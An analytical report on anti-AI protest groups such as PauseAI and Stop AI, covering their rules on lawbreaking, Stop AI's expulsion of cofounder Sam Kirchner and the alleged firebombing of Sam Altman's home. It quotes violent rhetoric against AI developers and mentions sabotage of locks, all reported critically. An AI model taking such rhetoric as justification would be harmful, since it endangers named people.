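None of the five protest groups below appears to have explicitly ruled out property damage. PauseAI and PauseAI US rule it out only by promising to obey the law. Stop AI, Pull the Plug and Stop the AI Race have made no such promise, so whether they rule it out depends on what they mean by "nonviolent".

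In the table, "no statement found" means that neither the group's published documents nor the press coverage contained a rule on the act. A group may still forbid the act, and it may well have rules that it gives only to members. The entries for Pull the Plug are based on press coverage.

| Group | Obstruction | Trespass | Interruption | Hunger strike | Property damage | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
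| PauseAI | Ruled out at protests where illegal | Ruled out at protests where illegal | Ruled out at protests where illegal; its chief executive opposes disruptive direct action | No statement found | Not named; ruled out at protests where illegal | Ruled out by name |
| PauseAI US | Ruled out; a volunteer keeps the pavement clear | Ruled out where illegal | Ruled out where illegal | No statement found | Not named; ruled out where illegal | Ruled out, including wording that someone could take for a threat |
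| Stop AI | Recommended and practised | Practised | Practised | Practised by a cofounder; no statement found | No statement found | Ruled out indirectly, by a commitment to nonviolent "statements" |
| Pull the Plug | No statement found | No statement found | Practised | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found |
| Stop the AI Race | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found | Practised by its organiser in 2025; no statement found | No statement found | Not named; its march page promises nonviolence |

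Stop AI needs a clear rule on sabotage more than the other groups do, because it has already come close to it by padlocking a door, which makes the door unusable until somebody cuts the chain. Most people would still call the February 2025 blockade obstruction, since the door worked again within hours and the protesters stayed beside it. If a member had glued the lock and gone home instead, it would probably have cost OpenAI less than the blockade did, but it would have been property damage by someone who wasn't there to answer for it.

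A group might prefer not to state a rule on damage. A ban on all damage could make organisers argue about chalk, stickers and a scratched door frame, and a detailed list can make whatever it leaves out look permitted. Stop AI could manage these problems by saying that its members do not break or disable anything and that they stay at the scene after every action, then dealing with minor cases such as chalk when someone complains.

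In September 2026 vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and at a nearby software company, and left graffiti that read "burn the data centers". Within the previous year, far-left or anarchist groups protesting about the climate and AI had claimed responsibility for criminal attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany, according to a Guardian article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. The article does not connect any of the five groups with these attacks, but a newcomer who has read about Montreal and wants to join a group that breaks the law should be able to find out whether it carries out such attacks.

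### Does lawbreaking prevent violence or lead to it?

Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five coleaders, told Goldman that the group's organising was all the more important after the attack on Altman's home because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Someone who believes that everybody is about to die and that writing to politicians is useless will probably not be satisfied with writing more letters. Joining a sit-in takes courage and may lead to a night in a cell. It also puts him among people who will notice if he starts talking about guns. Emma, the bartender from Pull the Plug, said she wanted to show others they don't have to feel powerless when they read about AI doom.

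The terrorism scholar Mauro Lubrano gives this argument some support. He told Goldman that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns about the machines disrupting their lives, and he expects more anti-AI violence if demands for accountability and democracy go unmet. He also thinks it would be wrong to blame attacks on the existence of protest groups. But he advises people in power to engage with the campaigners, which is not quite a case for blockades, because they could engage with PauseAI's lobbyists as easily as with somebody sitting in a doorway.

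The opposing worry is that a group that asks for volunteers willing to be arrested will attract people who care less about rules than the average leafleter does, and that a few of them may be willing to use violence. Members who stay may also grow impatient. If the group justified a blockade by the scale of the danger, and the company soon went back to work, a member might reasonably ask why the group does not try something stronger. Weiss-Blatt, the newsletter writer, pointed to the lockdown of OpenAI's offices in November 2025 as a warning sign.

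The case of Kirchner, whose alleged threats led to that lockdown, is only one case and can't settle whether the worry is justified, though it looks like strong evidence. He wanted to break the law before Stop AI existed, so the group did not give him the idea. More than a year of blockades may have worn away his patience, or it may have kept him peaceful for longer than handing out leaflets would have.

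Kaufmyn's history, however, suggests that repeated arrests don't lead everyone to more extreme action. She had spent short periods in jail over nuclear disarmament and international conflicts long before she sat down outside OpenAI, NDTV reported, and she was 69 when she began her latest term. She said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans", which might worry someone looking for signs of radicalisation, but her plan at the time was to hold demonstrations at City Hall and win over the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, an old acquaintance. Stop AI was blocking doors again by November.

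Fournes's objection, that disruption lets AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal, would hold even if no blockader ever hurt anyone. The evidence on whether disruption turns the public against the campaigners is thin so far. The conference speech was popular on Instagram, but people who like a protest video may have already agreed with the protest. Kaufmyn's jurors convicted her even though a leading AI researcher testified in her defence, but they had sworn to apply the law, and nobody asked them whether they wanted AI companies to stop.

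## Stop AI's expulsion of its cofounder Sam Kirchner

Sam Kirchner often said in public that he was committed to nonviolence, and his friends believed him. They also found him hot-headed and dogmatic, and he talked a lot about the possibility that AI would kill his sister. In November 2025, when he was 27, Stop AI expelled him for allegedly assaulting its leader. He then disappeared, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that police linked to him. Journalists could not reach him, so most of what the public knows about that week comes from people who had just fallen out with him.

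### The week of 16 November 2025

Stop AI had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. On 28 October the group elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who had joined earlier that year. Hall wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner's gloomy one, and later said this probably made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared".

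On Sunday 16 November, members met to plan a demonstration. According to Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn, Kirchner disagreed with the others about the wording of some messages and walked out, saying he would go ahead with his own idea. Hall said that Kirchner confronted him that evening, demanded access to the group's money and, when Hall refused, punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff checked him for concussion. Hall later showed a journalist his discharge form, which is evidence of the hospital visit but not of who hit him.

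Hall said Kirchner was apologetic on Monday morning but seemed torn. According to Hall, he complained that the movement was going too slowly and said, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Hall and Kaufmyn said members then called the San Francisco police, but nothing came of the call. Stop AI said in a later statement that it met Kirchner on the day of the assault, and that he accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. This may have been a separate conversation on Sunday night, or one of the accounts may have the day wrong.

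The group then handled the matter privately for a few days. Members thought Kirchner had to leave because of the alleged assault, but the situation seemed manageable. They were still in touch with him on Thursday evening.

Just before 4 a.m. on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He was due in court that day on charges over the group's protests at OpenAI. Stop AI's invitation to reporters, which Techdirt found, listed him among the defendants who would speak on the courthouse steps at 8 a.m. Kirchner didn't come, but Guido Reichstadter did and said he was willing to do "whatever it nonviolently takes", as Levy (2025) reported for the radio station KALW. Judge Maria Evangelista issued a bench warrant for Kirchner's arrest because he had failed to appear in court, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's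 criminal trial*.

After Kirchner missed the hearing, members went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. He had left his laptop and phone behind but taken his bicycle, and Kaufmyn suspected he had gone camping.

WIRED reported that police received a 911 call shortly before 11 a.m. about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. OpenAI told employees to stay inside that afternoon. It posted three pictures of the suspect on Slack, and told employees to remove their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of the security team wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity", and no attack followed.

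WIRED did not name the suspect in its first report. Stop AI named him in a public statement the next day, Saturday 22 November. By then it had taken these steps, according to the statement and to Hall and Kaufmyn:

1. It refused to give Kirchner access to its money on Sunday.
2. It told the police about him on Monday, and again on Friday after members found his home empty.
3. It expelled him. Stop AI did not give a date, but he announced that he was out before dawn on Friday.
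4. It warned the security teams of the main American companies developing superintelligence, also after finding the empty home.
5. It published his name and its reasons for worrying about him.

### Had he made a threat or bought a weapon?

Stop AI said in its statement that it was "unaware of any specific threat that has been issued". But according to Goldman, people who called the police on Friday said Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". The difference is harder to explain because at least some of the 911 calls about Kirchner came from his own associates. A frightened caller may have described a fear as if it were a threat, a dispatcher may have shortened what the caller said, or a caller may have heard something from Kirchner that the people who wrote the statement had not.

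OpenAI told staff, in milder words, that according to its information Kirchner had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". It did not say where this information came from. If it came from Stop AI's warning, and the police also got theirs from Stop AI members, all three accounts would rest on the same few people, and their agreement would add little to what those people said.

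Accounts differ even more on whether there was a weapon. WIRED described a police radio recording in which someone named the suspect and alleged that he may have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites. The police later warned that he could be armed and dangerous, according to a San Francisco Standard report that Techdirt relayed. Stop AI said that up to Thursday evening its members had not believed he had a weapon or a way to get one. No public report shows that he obtained one.

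It is also uncertain what Kirchner wanted the money for. Transformer reported that the assaulted member had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that he wanted to buy a weapon with the group's funds. Both attributed this to Stop AI, but Stop AI's statement said only that the victim had refused to give Kirchner access to funds, and that Kirchner's behaviour and remarks had made the victim fear he "might procure a weapon". Hall told a journalist that he had been concerned about what Kirchner might spend the money on. The journalists seem to have reported Hall's worry about what Kirchner might buy as an actual attempt to buy it.

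The remark about nonviolence also exists in two versions. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal article, says that Kirchner told a friend at their last meeting that he was done and that it was "too late for nonviolence". This may be the same conversation that Hall described. Neither version mentions a target or a plan. Someone who says this may be preparing for violence, or may be exhausted and want to give up activism.

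According to Hall and Kaufmyn, Stop AI's members argued about the wording of their messages, Hall and Kirchner then argued about money, and Kirchner rejected nonviolence the next day. Nobody has reported that any other member took his side. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) relays a Guardian report that Kirchner vanished after an internal dispute about whether Stop AI should remain nonviolent, which could give the impression that the group was divided on the question.

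### Stop AI's public statement

Stop AI began by saying that it was "deeply committed to nonviolence and protecting human life". It then said that Kirchner, "one of our members", had "betrayed our core values". It did not mention that Kirchner, who had spoken for the group in interviews, was one of its two cofounders. Readers who had never heard of Stop AI would probably have imagined a troubled recruit.

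Stop AI rejected Kirchner's actions "in the strongest possible terms" and said it wished no harm on anyone, including the people developing superintelligence. Few outsiders would otherwise have heard about the alleged assault, and the group disavowed it partly to warn people about something that might still happen.

Stop AI also admitted that its members had been in contact with Kirchner on Thursday evening and "did not believe he posed an immediate threat". This partly excuses the group for not warning anyone sooner, but it was also embarrassing to publish, because readers could ask why members were so relaxed about a man who had reportedly beaten their leader and given up on nonviolence. According to the same statement, the victim had feared an attack on AI company employees. Perhaps Kirchner's apology reassured people, or the victim was more worried than the others.

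Near the end, the group addressed Kirchner directly: "We care about you. Please let us know you're okay." It added that, as far as it knew, he had not yet "crossed a line you can't come back from". The appeal was practical as well as kind, because Stop AI had said he might be a danger to himself and others, and someone who thinks he has already ruined his life has less reason to stop. But the group ended with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win."

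When somebody posted WIRED's report and the statements on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called that ending "really inappropriate" on a day when hundreds of people were afraid of being hurt. The commenter also objected to the line about coming back, and said that Kirchner had to stop working on AI issues in any capacity. Another reader replied that the group presumably meant he had not actually harmed anyone yet, but by Stop AI's own account he had already harmed Hall. The appeal for him to make contact was sensible, but the slogan was better suited to a protest placard, and an OpenAI employee who had spent the afternoon locked in an office could easily have found it menacing.

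### The response of PauseAI US

PauseAI US had an easier statement to write because Kirchner was not its member and it had no disciplinary decision to defend. It said that PauseAI "condemns violence and threats of violence categorically" and that Stop AI was a completely separate organisation. It also mentioned the split over illegal actions, citing the chaining of OpenAI's doors as an example. This distanced PauseAI US from both the threat and the blockades, but a hurried reader might have concluded that one had led to the other, though the two were different.

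PauseAI US also disclosed that it had worked with Kirchner on the February 2024 protest. It said that it had been the main organiser and that the protest had followed PauseAI US's rules. The disclosure makes its claim of separation more believable, because it volunteered the fact that critics would most likely have used against it. Disclosing this was also prudent, because journalists could find the protest themselves, and Transformer mentioned it within days. PauseAI US did not say whether its organisers had noticed anything worrying about Kirchner at the time.

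The international PauseAI set similar limits. Fournes said that people at its protests stood in one place and did not block streets or stop anyone going to work. At the time, PauseAI also counted property damage as violence, although its published codes do not include that definition.

### Evidence for and against Stop AI's commitment

The call to the police on Monday is the best evidence in Stop AI's favour. Hardly anyone outside the group knew about the alleged assault, Kirchner had apologised, and members could easily have kept the matter among themselves. They had taken risks together as activists, and several of them, including Kirchner, were facing criminal charges. Reporting him meant telling the police that one of the defendants might be dangerous. The evidence that they called on Monday is Hall's and Kaufmyn's word, but the police could contradict them if the claim were false.

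The expulsion alone is weak evidence that Stop AI rejects violence. Any group would probably expel a member who punched its leader, whatever it thought about violence against strangers. Kirchner, a cofounder, also resented the direction in which Hall, the new leader, was taking the group, so Stop AI had reasons to want Kirchner gone that were unrelated to the safety of OpenAI's staff. The warnings to the AI companies are stronger evidence, because Stop AI regarded those companies as its enemies and still contacted them to protect their employees.

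By Friday, the group also had selfish reasons to speak. If Kirchner had attacked somebody and it had then emerged that Stop AI knew of his remarks and said nothing, the organisation would probably not have survived. But publishing his name led nearly every later article about the group to connect it with an alleged plan to harm people, and critics have cited the case ever since as evidence that talk of extinction radicalises people. Even City Journal, which thought Stop AI's ideology could help produce an assassin, gave the group credit for alerting the police and publicising the disappearance when it might have kept quiet.

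But Kirchner, who gave up on nonviolence, was a cofounder. He had worked on the cause for well over a year, had repeatedly promised in public to be peaceful, and knew the group's arguments for nonviolence better than almost anyone. If those arguments did not keep him peaceful, outsiders have little reason to think they will work on every new volunteer. His friends had noticed he was under strain, and one older activist, who had once become depressed while campaigning against nuclear weapons, sometimes told him to tone it down and take a breath. An adviser to the group later felt responsible for not having seen how far he might go.

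Stop AI had also tolerated violent imagery. At one of its protests, City Journal reported, someone dressed as a robot with OpenAI's logo pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head. In September 2024, according to Techdirt, Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AI developers in proportion to the danger they posed, "many would have a bullet put through their head". The statement was conditional, and nothing suggests that he meant to hurt anybody. But Techdirt also noted that Stop AI had said it did not permit "even joking about violence". Either the group adopted that rule later or it enforced the rule loosely. PauseAI US, which turns away signs with blood on them, probably would not have allowed the mock shooting.

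Stop AI was also slow to warn the AI companies. It warned them nearly five days after the alleged assault and issued its public statement after about six. Members had good reasons not to name Kirchner publicly on Monday. They might have been wrong about him, and a public accusation could have destabilized him further. These reasons apply much less to a private message to OpenAI's security staff, who already knew his face from the blockades and could have watched for him quietly. This is easier to see in hindsight, and even PauseAI's Safeguarding Protocol, published months later, doesn't include a step for warning an intended victim. But if Hall already feared on Sunday or Monday that Kirchner might attack employees, Stop AI should have warned the companies then.

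The case is decent evidence that the people running Stop AI in November 2025 were sincere in rejecting violence, but much weaker evidence that the group could stop a determined member from committing it. Stop AI itself withheld some money, then relied on the police, who did not find Kirchner.

### What Stop AI changed afterwards

Hall said after the disappearance that Stop AI would talk more about the chance of a better future and rely less on frightening people, though he still found the truth frightening. He also suggested a global general strike before AI replaced too many workers for a strike to have force. A hopeful message might help someone like Kirchner, who seems to have been worn down by fear. But on the day Kirchner vanished, Kaufmyn told reporters there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, according to KQED.

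Stop AI's leadership changed again, and by April 2026 the group had five coleaders, Goldman reported. The group has not publicly explained the change. Sharing control would make it harder for one angry person to take over the group's money or message, though in November a single leader was able to refuse Kirchner the funds.

The case probably did not cause Reichstadter's departure. UnHerd reported that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, three months before Kirchner's expulsion, and that he kept some ties with the group. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) still called him arguably the most radical activist "currently affiliated with Stop AI".

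Stop AI stood by civil disobedience. Kaufmyn defended the OpenAI blockade at her trial, and members sat down in front of Anthropic's entrance in November 2026. The group also slightly broadened its commitment to nonviolence. In November 2025 it spoke of "the principles and the practice of nonviolence", and in April 2026 it said that the commitment covered statements as well as actions, which would rule out another post about bullets. There are no public reports of new nonviolence training, closer screening of members, or a written procedure for responding to a member who talks as Kirchner did.

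### Kirchner's status in late 2026

Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, according to Goldman, and in July Omni reported that nobody knew where he was. By late 2026 there was no public report that anyone had found him. At a press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, Gazetteer SF asked her about him. She turned to the livestream camera and asked him to get in touch, adding that everyone could learn from earlier mistakes and "go forward in unity". That sounds like an offer to take him back. She may only have wanted to reassure him, but Stop AI should make clear whether a man it expelled for an alleged assault could rejoin.

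Judge Evangelista issued the warrant because Kirchner missed a hearing on trespassing and related charges. No charge against him over the alleged assault or threats is on public record, and no court has examined either. The evidence for the assault is Hall's account, with some support from Kaufmyn and the hospital form, and Stop AI's claim that Kirchner accepted responsibility. The evidence that he rejected nonviolence is what Hall and a friend said they heard. The reported threat to "murder people" comes from callers the police have not publicly named, and the suggestion that he bought weapons comes from a radio recording that nobody has publicly confirmed.

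## Statements after the attack on Sam Altman's home

Somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco before dawn on Friday 10 April 2026. It hit a security gate, which burned briefly until guards put the fire out, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Authorities allege that less than an hour later the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene. Nobody was hurt in either place.

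The suspect had used both PauseAI's Discord server and Stop AI's online forum, so the groups had to explain what they knew about him as well as condemn the attack.

### The suspect and the court case

Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended community college. Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). In their complaint, they accuse him of throwing a device at two neighbouring houses with the same owner. They also say he was carrying a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction", listed AI executives' names and addresses, and encouraged others to continue his "work".

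The man accused of the attack faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and two federal charges. The state charges carry penalties ranging from 19 years to life in prison, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). One of the federal charges, possession of an unregistered firearm, seems to refer to the Molotov cocktail, because the law cited in the Justice Department's complaint counts an incendiary device as a firearm. Some reports have taken the charge to mean a gun.

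Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May 2026. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said that he had been in a mental health crisis and had no desire to harm anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that she called the case "a property crime at best". She also told reporters that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger from AI.

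The latest public report of the case seems to be from 8 July, when a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which allows some defendants to receive treatment instead of standing trial. Ward said the defence was not seeking diversion at that time. She also said he had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. No verdict has been publicly reported, so the allegations remain unproven.

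### The shooting on 12 April

PauseAI condemned a single attack in its first statement, but a later essay referred to "the attacks on Sam Altman and his home" without explaining the plural. PauseAI probably meant to include an incident early on Sunday 12 April, when a passenger in a Honda apparently fired a shot at Altman's property. The car had already driven past once, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's San Francisco home hit by drive-by shooting*. Police traced the car by its number plate, arrested two people in their twenties for negligent discharge of a firearm, and found three guns at their home.

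Negligent discharge is a much less serious accusation than attempted murder, and it does not imply that anyone meant to hit Altman. In the first days after the shooting, police had not confirmed a link with the Molotov cocktail or given a motive, according to International Business Times Australia's *Sam Altman Targeted in Second Attack on San Francisco Home*. The coverage does not connect the two people with any campaign group. PauseAI may have been right to call the shooting an attack, but the police had not publicly concluded that it was one.

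### What the groups disclosed about the suspect

PauseAI gave the most detailed account of the suspect in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). The organisation said that he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. By its account, none contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in the organisation, took part in no campaigns and attended no events. PauseAI banned him after hearing about the attack.

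PauseAI also disclosed that a moderator had begun to delete the suspect's messages. It said that it normally does this when it bans someone, and that it stopped the moderator after realising the messages might matter to an investigation. The practice is sensible for spammers, but after an arrest for a firebombing it could destroy evidence, or at least look like an attempt to. An organisation that only wanted to look good would not have volunteered this. However, anyone reading the server could have noticed the messages disappearing, so PauseAI may have expected the story to come out anyway.

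PauseAI did not publish the messages or say how many the moderator had deleted, whether anyone had restored them, or whether it had given copies to the police. Outsiders therefore have to rely on PauseAI's claim that none was an explicit call to violence, unless the messages come up in court.

Stop AI's contact with him was much shorter. In a post on X that Goldman quoted, the group said that several months before the attack he had joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone gave him "a firm 'yes'", and he stopped using the forum.

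The answer was correct, and a group that wanted to encourage violence is unlikely to have given it. But the question was an odd one for a newcomer to ask. He may have wanted to know whether he could discuss violence, or he may have been looking for people who approved of it. Asking why he wanted to know might have revealed his reason, but Stop AI did not say whether anyone asked. If the exchange took place after Kirchner's expulsion in November 2025, members had a recent reason to take such a question seriously, but "several months" is too vague to establish whether it did.

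Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI has suggested that it knew about his contact with the other before the attack. An ambiguous message and an odd question are each fairly easy to dismiss, but together they would have been more worrying. However, the two groups do not work together, and a shared list of people who had said something odd online would include many harmless people and give two campaign groups a file on strangers who had never agreed to it.

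### Was the flagged message the one from December?

On 3 December 2025, an account linked to Moreno-Gama wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." This was probably the message PauseAI's moderators flagged. It fits PauseAI's description because it doesn't explicitly call for violence but could be read as hinting at it. It also appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI locked down its offices because of Kirchner, when moderators may well have been watching for such hints.

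But neither PauseAI nor Goldman identifies the flagged message, and the guess could easily be wrong. PauseAI urges people to act, and "close to midnight" is a common way to say disaster is near. Before the attack, a moderator could have read the message as an ordinary complaint that people were talking too much.

If that message was the one PauseAI's moderators flagged, they noticed him four months before the attack, and apparently before PauseAI published its community code. That would count in their favour, because they would have been enforcing a standard without a published rule to point to. If it was not, they found another of the 34 messages more worrying, and the public has not seen it. PauseAI could show which message it was by giving the date of the warning.

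### The statements compared

The table covers PauseAI's two texts, Holly Elmore's interview with Goldman on behalf of PauseAI US, Stop AI's post on X, and remarks by Stop AI coleader Valerie Sizemore. The comparison is uneven because PauseAI could draft its statement carefully, while Elmore was answering a reporter's questions. Goldman's article also contains only selected sentences from her and from Stop AI, so "None quoted" does not mean that Elmore or Stop AI said nothing on the point.

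| | PauseAI's statement | PauseAI US (Elmore) | Stop AI | PauseAI's later essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemnation | Condemns the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" | Calls the attack "this horrible event"; says the rule against violence has always been clear | Condemns the violence; says it has always been nonviolent | Calls acts of violence "fundamentally unacceptable" |
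| Moral or tactical reason | Moral: everyone deserves to be safe | None quoted | None quoted | Moral: violence is wrong, whatever its effect on the campaign |
| Facts disclosed | 34 messages, one warning, the ban, the interrupted deletion | He used the global server and got no further in "onboarding" | His question about violence, the answer and his silence afterwards | None |
| Denial of membership | Denies any role, campaigning, attendance at events or support | Denies any official role | Says he was never a member | None |
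| Sympathy for the victim | Wishes Altman, his family and everyone affected "safety and peace" | None quoted | None quoted | None |
| Restatement of the cause | Long; cites experts and politicians | Describes lobbying and a demonstration in Washington | Says that nonviolent organising is now more important | Long; quotes Altman's own warning about AI |
| Criticism of accusers | Calls some commentators "opportunistic" and wrong | Says she was "really smeared" | None quoted | None |

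PauseAI was the only one of the three groups quoted as expressing sympathy for Altman, and it did so before discussing the suspect or defending itself. Sympathy is easy to express, but a group that regarded Altman as a legitimate target would find it awkward to do so, and a follower who saw him that way could learn from the statement that PauseAI did not.

None of the April statements, at least as published or quoted, relied on the argument that violence damages the cause. That argument is useful for persuading an angry volunteer, but it would be insensitive to make it to a man whose gate had just been on fire. In its code for protesters, PauseAI tells volunteers to avoid violence because it undermines the message. The choice of reason may therefore depend as much on the audience as on what PauseAI believes.

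The longest part of PauseAI's statement is about the risks of AI and the need for public participation. Journalists had just called PauseAI extreme, so it had a reason to explain that many experts share its concern. But because this part is longer than the account of the suspect, readers who wanted to know what PauseAI knew about him might suspect that it was using the attack to campaign. A short statement with a link to its usual arguments would have avoided this.

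PauseAI had better grounds for correcting the commentators who called the suspect a "PauseAI activist". The label implies that he did something for the organisation, and there is no evidence of that. PauseAI then accused a handful of commentators of exploiting the attack to make the movement look dangerous. Some may have been, but others, such as the newsletter writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, were asking whether talk of extinction radicalises people, which is a fair question even if the suspect never attended a meeting. In the same statement, PauseAI said it welcomed scrutiny of its methods and values.

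Altman suggested that a critical profile in The New Yorker might have played a role in the attack, and wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He also said that fear and anxiety about AI were justified. In the passages that reporters quoted, he did not blame any of the campaign groups.

### PauseAI's essay on respectful dialogue

PauseAI's later essay begins with the attacks but is mainly about how campaigners should treat people they disagree with. PauseAI wrote that violence is contrary to the organisation and its objectives, "but more to the point" it is morally wrong. Unlike the protesters' code, the essay puts the moral reason above the organisation's interests.

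The essay also contains an argument against violence that the April statement lacks, although PauseAI does not present it as one. According to the essay, many people in the industry believe they are trapped in a race they cannot stop. Some have left and joined PauseAI, whose chief executive and many of whose staff and volunteers are software engineers or machine learning specialists who used to work in the industry. If this is right, hurting one executive would not stop the race, and the attack might frighten an engineer who could have become a colleague. It is also harder to hate people for being trapped than for being evil, so a protester who believed this would probably not call a speaker a murderer, as a Stop AI member did in 2025.

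PauseAI also tries to offer hope, saying that its supporters are "not so-called doomers" and that a pause is "entirely achievable". PauseAI thinks despair can lead to violence, and someone who believes a pause is achievable may be less likely to despair. But the essay also quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within three decades. The two claims are compatible, but a frightened reader may remember only the estimate.

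One reader agreed in a comment under the essay that violence would not solve the problem, since the problem was the race, and advised campaigners to keep emotion out of it and follow the best path to the goal. The reader was repeating the tactical argument, despite presumably having just read that the moral one was more important. A single comment is weak evidence about PauseAI's supporters, but it suggests that one essay may not change how they think about violence.

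### What "not a member" means

Goldman reported that both PauseAI and Stop AI said the suspect had never been a member. PauseAI's statement lists what he had not done for the organisation, and does not use the word "member" about him. The list is more informative, because "member" has no obvious meaning for a group whose server anyone can join.

Stop AI's denial that the man was a member is straightforward, because he introduced himself, asked one question and left. PauseAI's case is harder, since he was part of its online community for about two years and posted from time to time. When its moderators warned him, the organisation accepted some responsibility for his behaviour there. But he was not a volunteer, and PauseAI had no authority over what he did in Texas.

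Elmore added that the server was global and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise, and that he "didn't get any further in onboarding". The word "further" suggests that joining the server is an early step towards volunteering, even if most people stop there. According to Elmore, PauseAI vets its volunteers carefully, but this does not help with people on the server who have not volunteered.

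If, as the denial says, he had no role in PauseAI and no support from it, then almost certainly nobody there sent him. But he could have absorbed ideas from the server without joining the organisation, and a moderator could have missed a warning sign whether or not he was a member. He was a user of PauseAI's public server whom its moderators had once warned, so calling him an activist exaggerates the connection, while saying only that he was never a member plays it down.

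Groups should also count people consistently. If an organisation counts its server's users to show how large it is, it cannot fairly treat them as strangers when the police arrest one. In November 2025, Stop AI called Kirchner "one of our members" when he was a cofounder. The word "members" made his connection to the group sound looser than it was, so journalists should ask what a group means by it.

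### Do peaceful groups prevent lone attacks?

PauseAI argued that peaceful groups make attacks less likely. It said that people who fear for their future look for ways to act, and a movement can give them petitions, protests and meetings with politicians. Without such movements, it said, there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. Sizemore made a similar argument for Stop AI's nonviolent organising.

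The argument is plausible, but neither group offered evidence for it. PauseAI cited nuclear weapons and climate change only as examples of organised public participation turning concern into policy, which is a separate claim. The argument is also convenient for PauseAI, because it makes an attack by someone on its server a reason to support the group.

If the allegations are true, Moreno-Gama's case is awkward for this argument. PauseAI stressed that he had joined no campaigns and attended no events, to show how little he had to do with the organisation. But by its own theory, campaigns and events might have kept him peaceful. A moderator was worried enough to warn him, but PauseAI did not say whether anyone also invited him to a local meeting or gave him something to do. At Stop AI, he learned that talk of violence would get him banned and then disappeared. Both groups enforced their rules,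 but as far as the public knows, neither got him involved in its work.

He was not obviously isolated either. His parents said they had been trying to get him effective treatment, and Ward told a judge that he began seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026, Courthouse News reported. If he was psychotic in April, a petition would probably not have made much difference.

It is uncertain whether the attacker acted alone. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were looking for a young woman as a possible co-conspirator because she had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout. That request is weak evidence, and no public report connects her with a campaign group. But PauseAI had called him "a lone individual" within days of the attack, before the police had finished investigating.

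Kirchner's case gives some support to one part of PauseAI's argument. His colleagues called the police after he reportedly gave up on nonviolence, whereas nobody at PauseAI knew Moreno-Gama well enough to notice a comparable change. A close group can therefore be well placed to notice when someone is dangerous. The case does not show that the group makes people less dangerous, since Kirchner had spent more than a year in Stop AI by then.

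To show that joining a peaceful group prevents violence, researchers would have to compare people who joined with similar people who did not. Counting attacks by members would be misleading, because people who sign up to hand out leaflets were probably more peaceful than average before they joined. Comparing cities with and without a PauseAI group would have a similar problem, since the groups are likely to form where many people worry about AI.

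Attacks are also too rare for such comparisons to work well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 100,000 people who are badly frightened of AI would attempt an attack in a given year, and that joining a group halves the risk. Among 10,000 frightened people, there would be an average of one attempt every ten years if none joined and one every twenty years if all did. Nobody could detect that benefit from a few years of news reports. For the same reason, one alleged attack by a user of PauseAI's server does not refute the argument.

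Attitudes would be easier to study than attacks. PauseAI could survey new volunteers anonymously on whether violence against AI developers could ever be justified, then repeat the survey a year later. If it had more applicants than it could train at once, it could also survey those still waiting, at the same times. People might lie, especially about something so incriminating, and someone who disapproves of violence might still commit it. But if approval fell among the volunteers and stayed the same among those waiting, PauseAI would have some evidence for its claim.

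It could also publish a yearly count, without identifying anyone, of the messages its moderators flagged as possibly violent. It would include how the moderators responded to each one and whether the person later joined in peaceful activities, came back with something worse, or disappeared. If most people who received a warning disappeared, as the suspect did from Stop AI's forum, the outlet would not be reaching many of the people who needed it most.

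## Eliezer Yudkowsky and other researchers on attacks and state force

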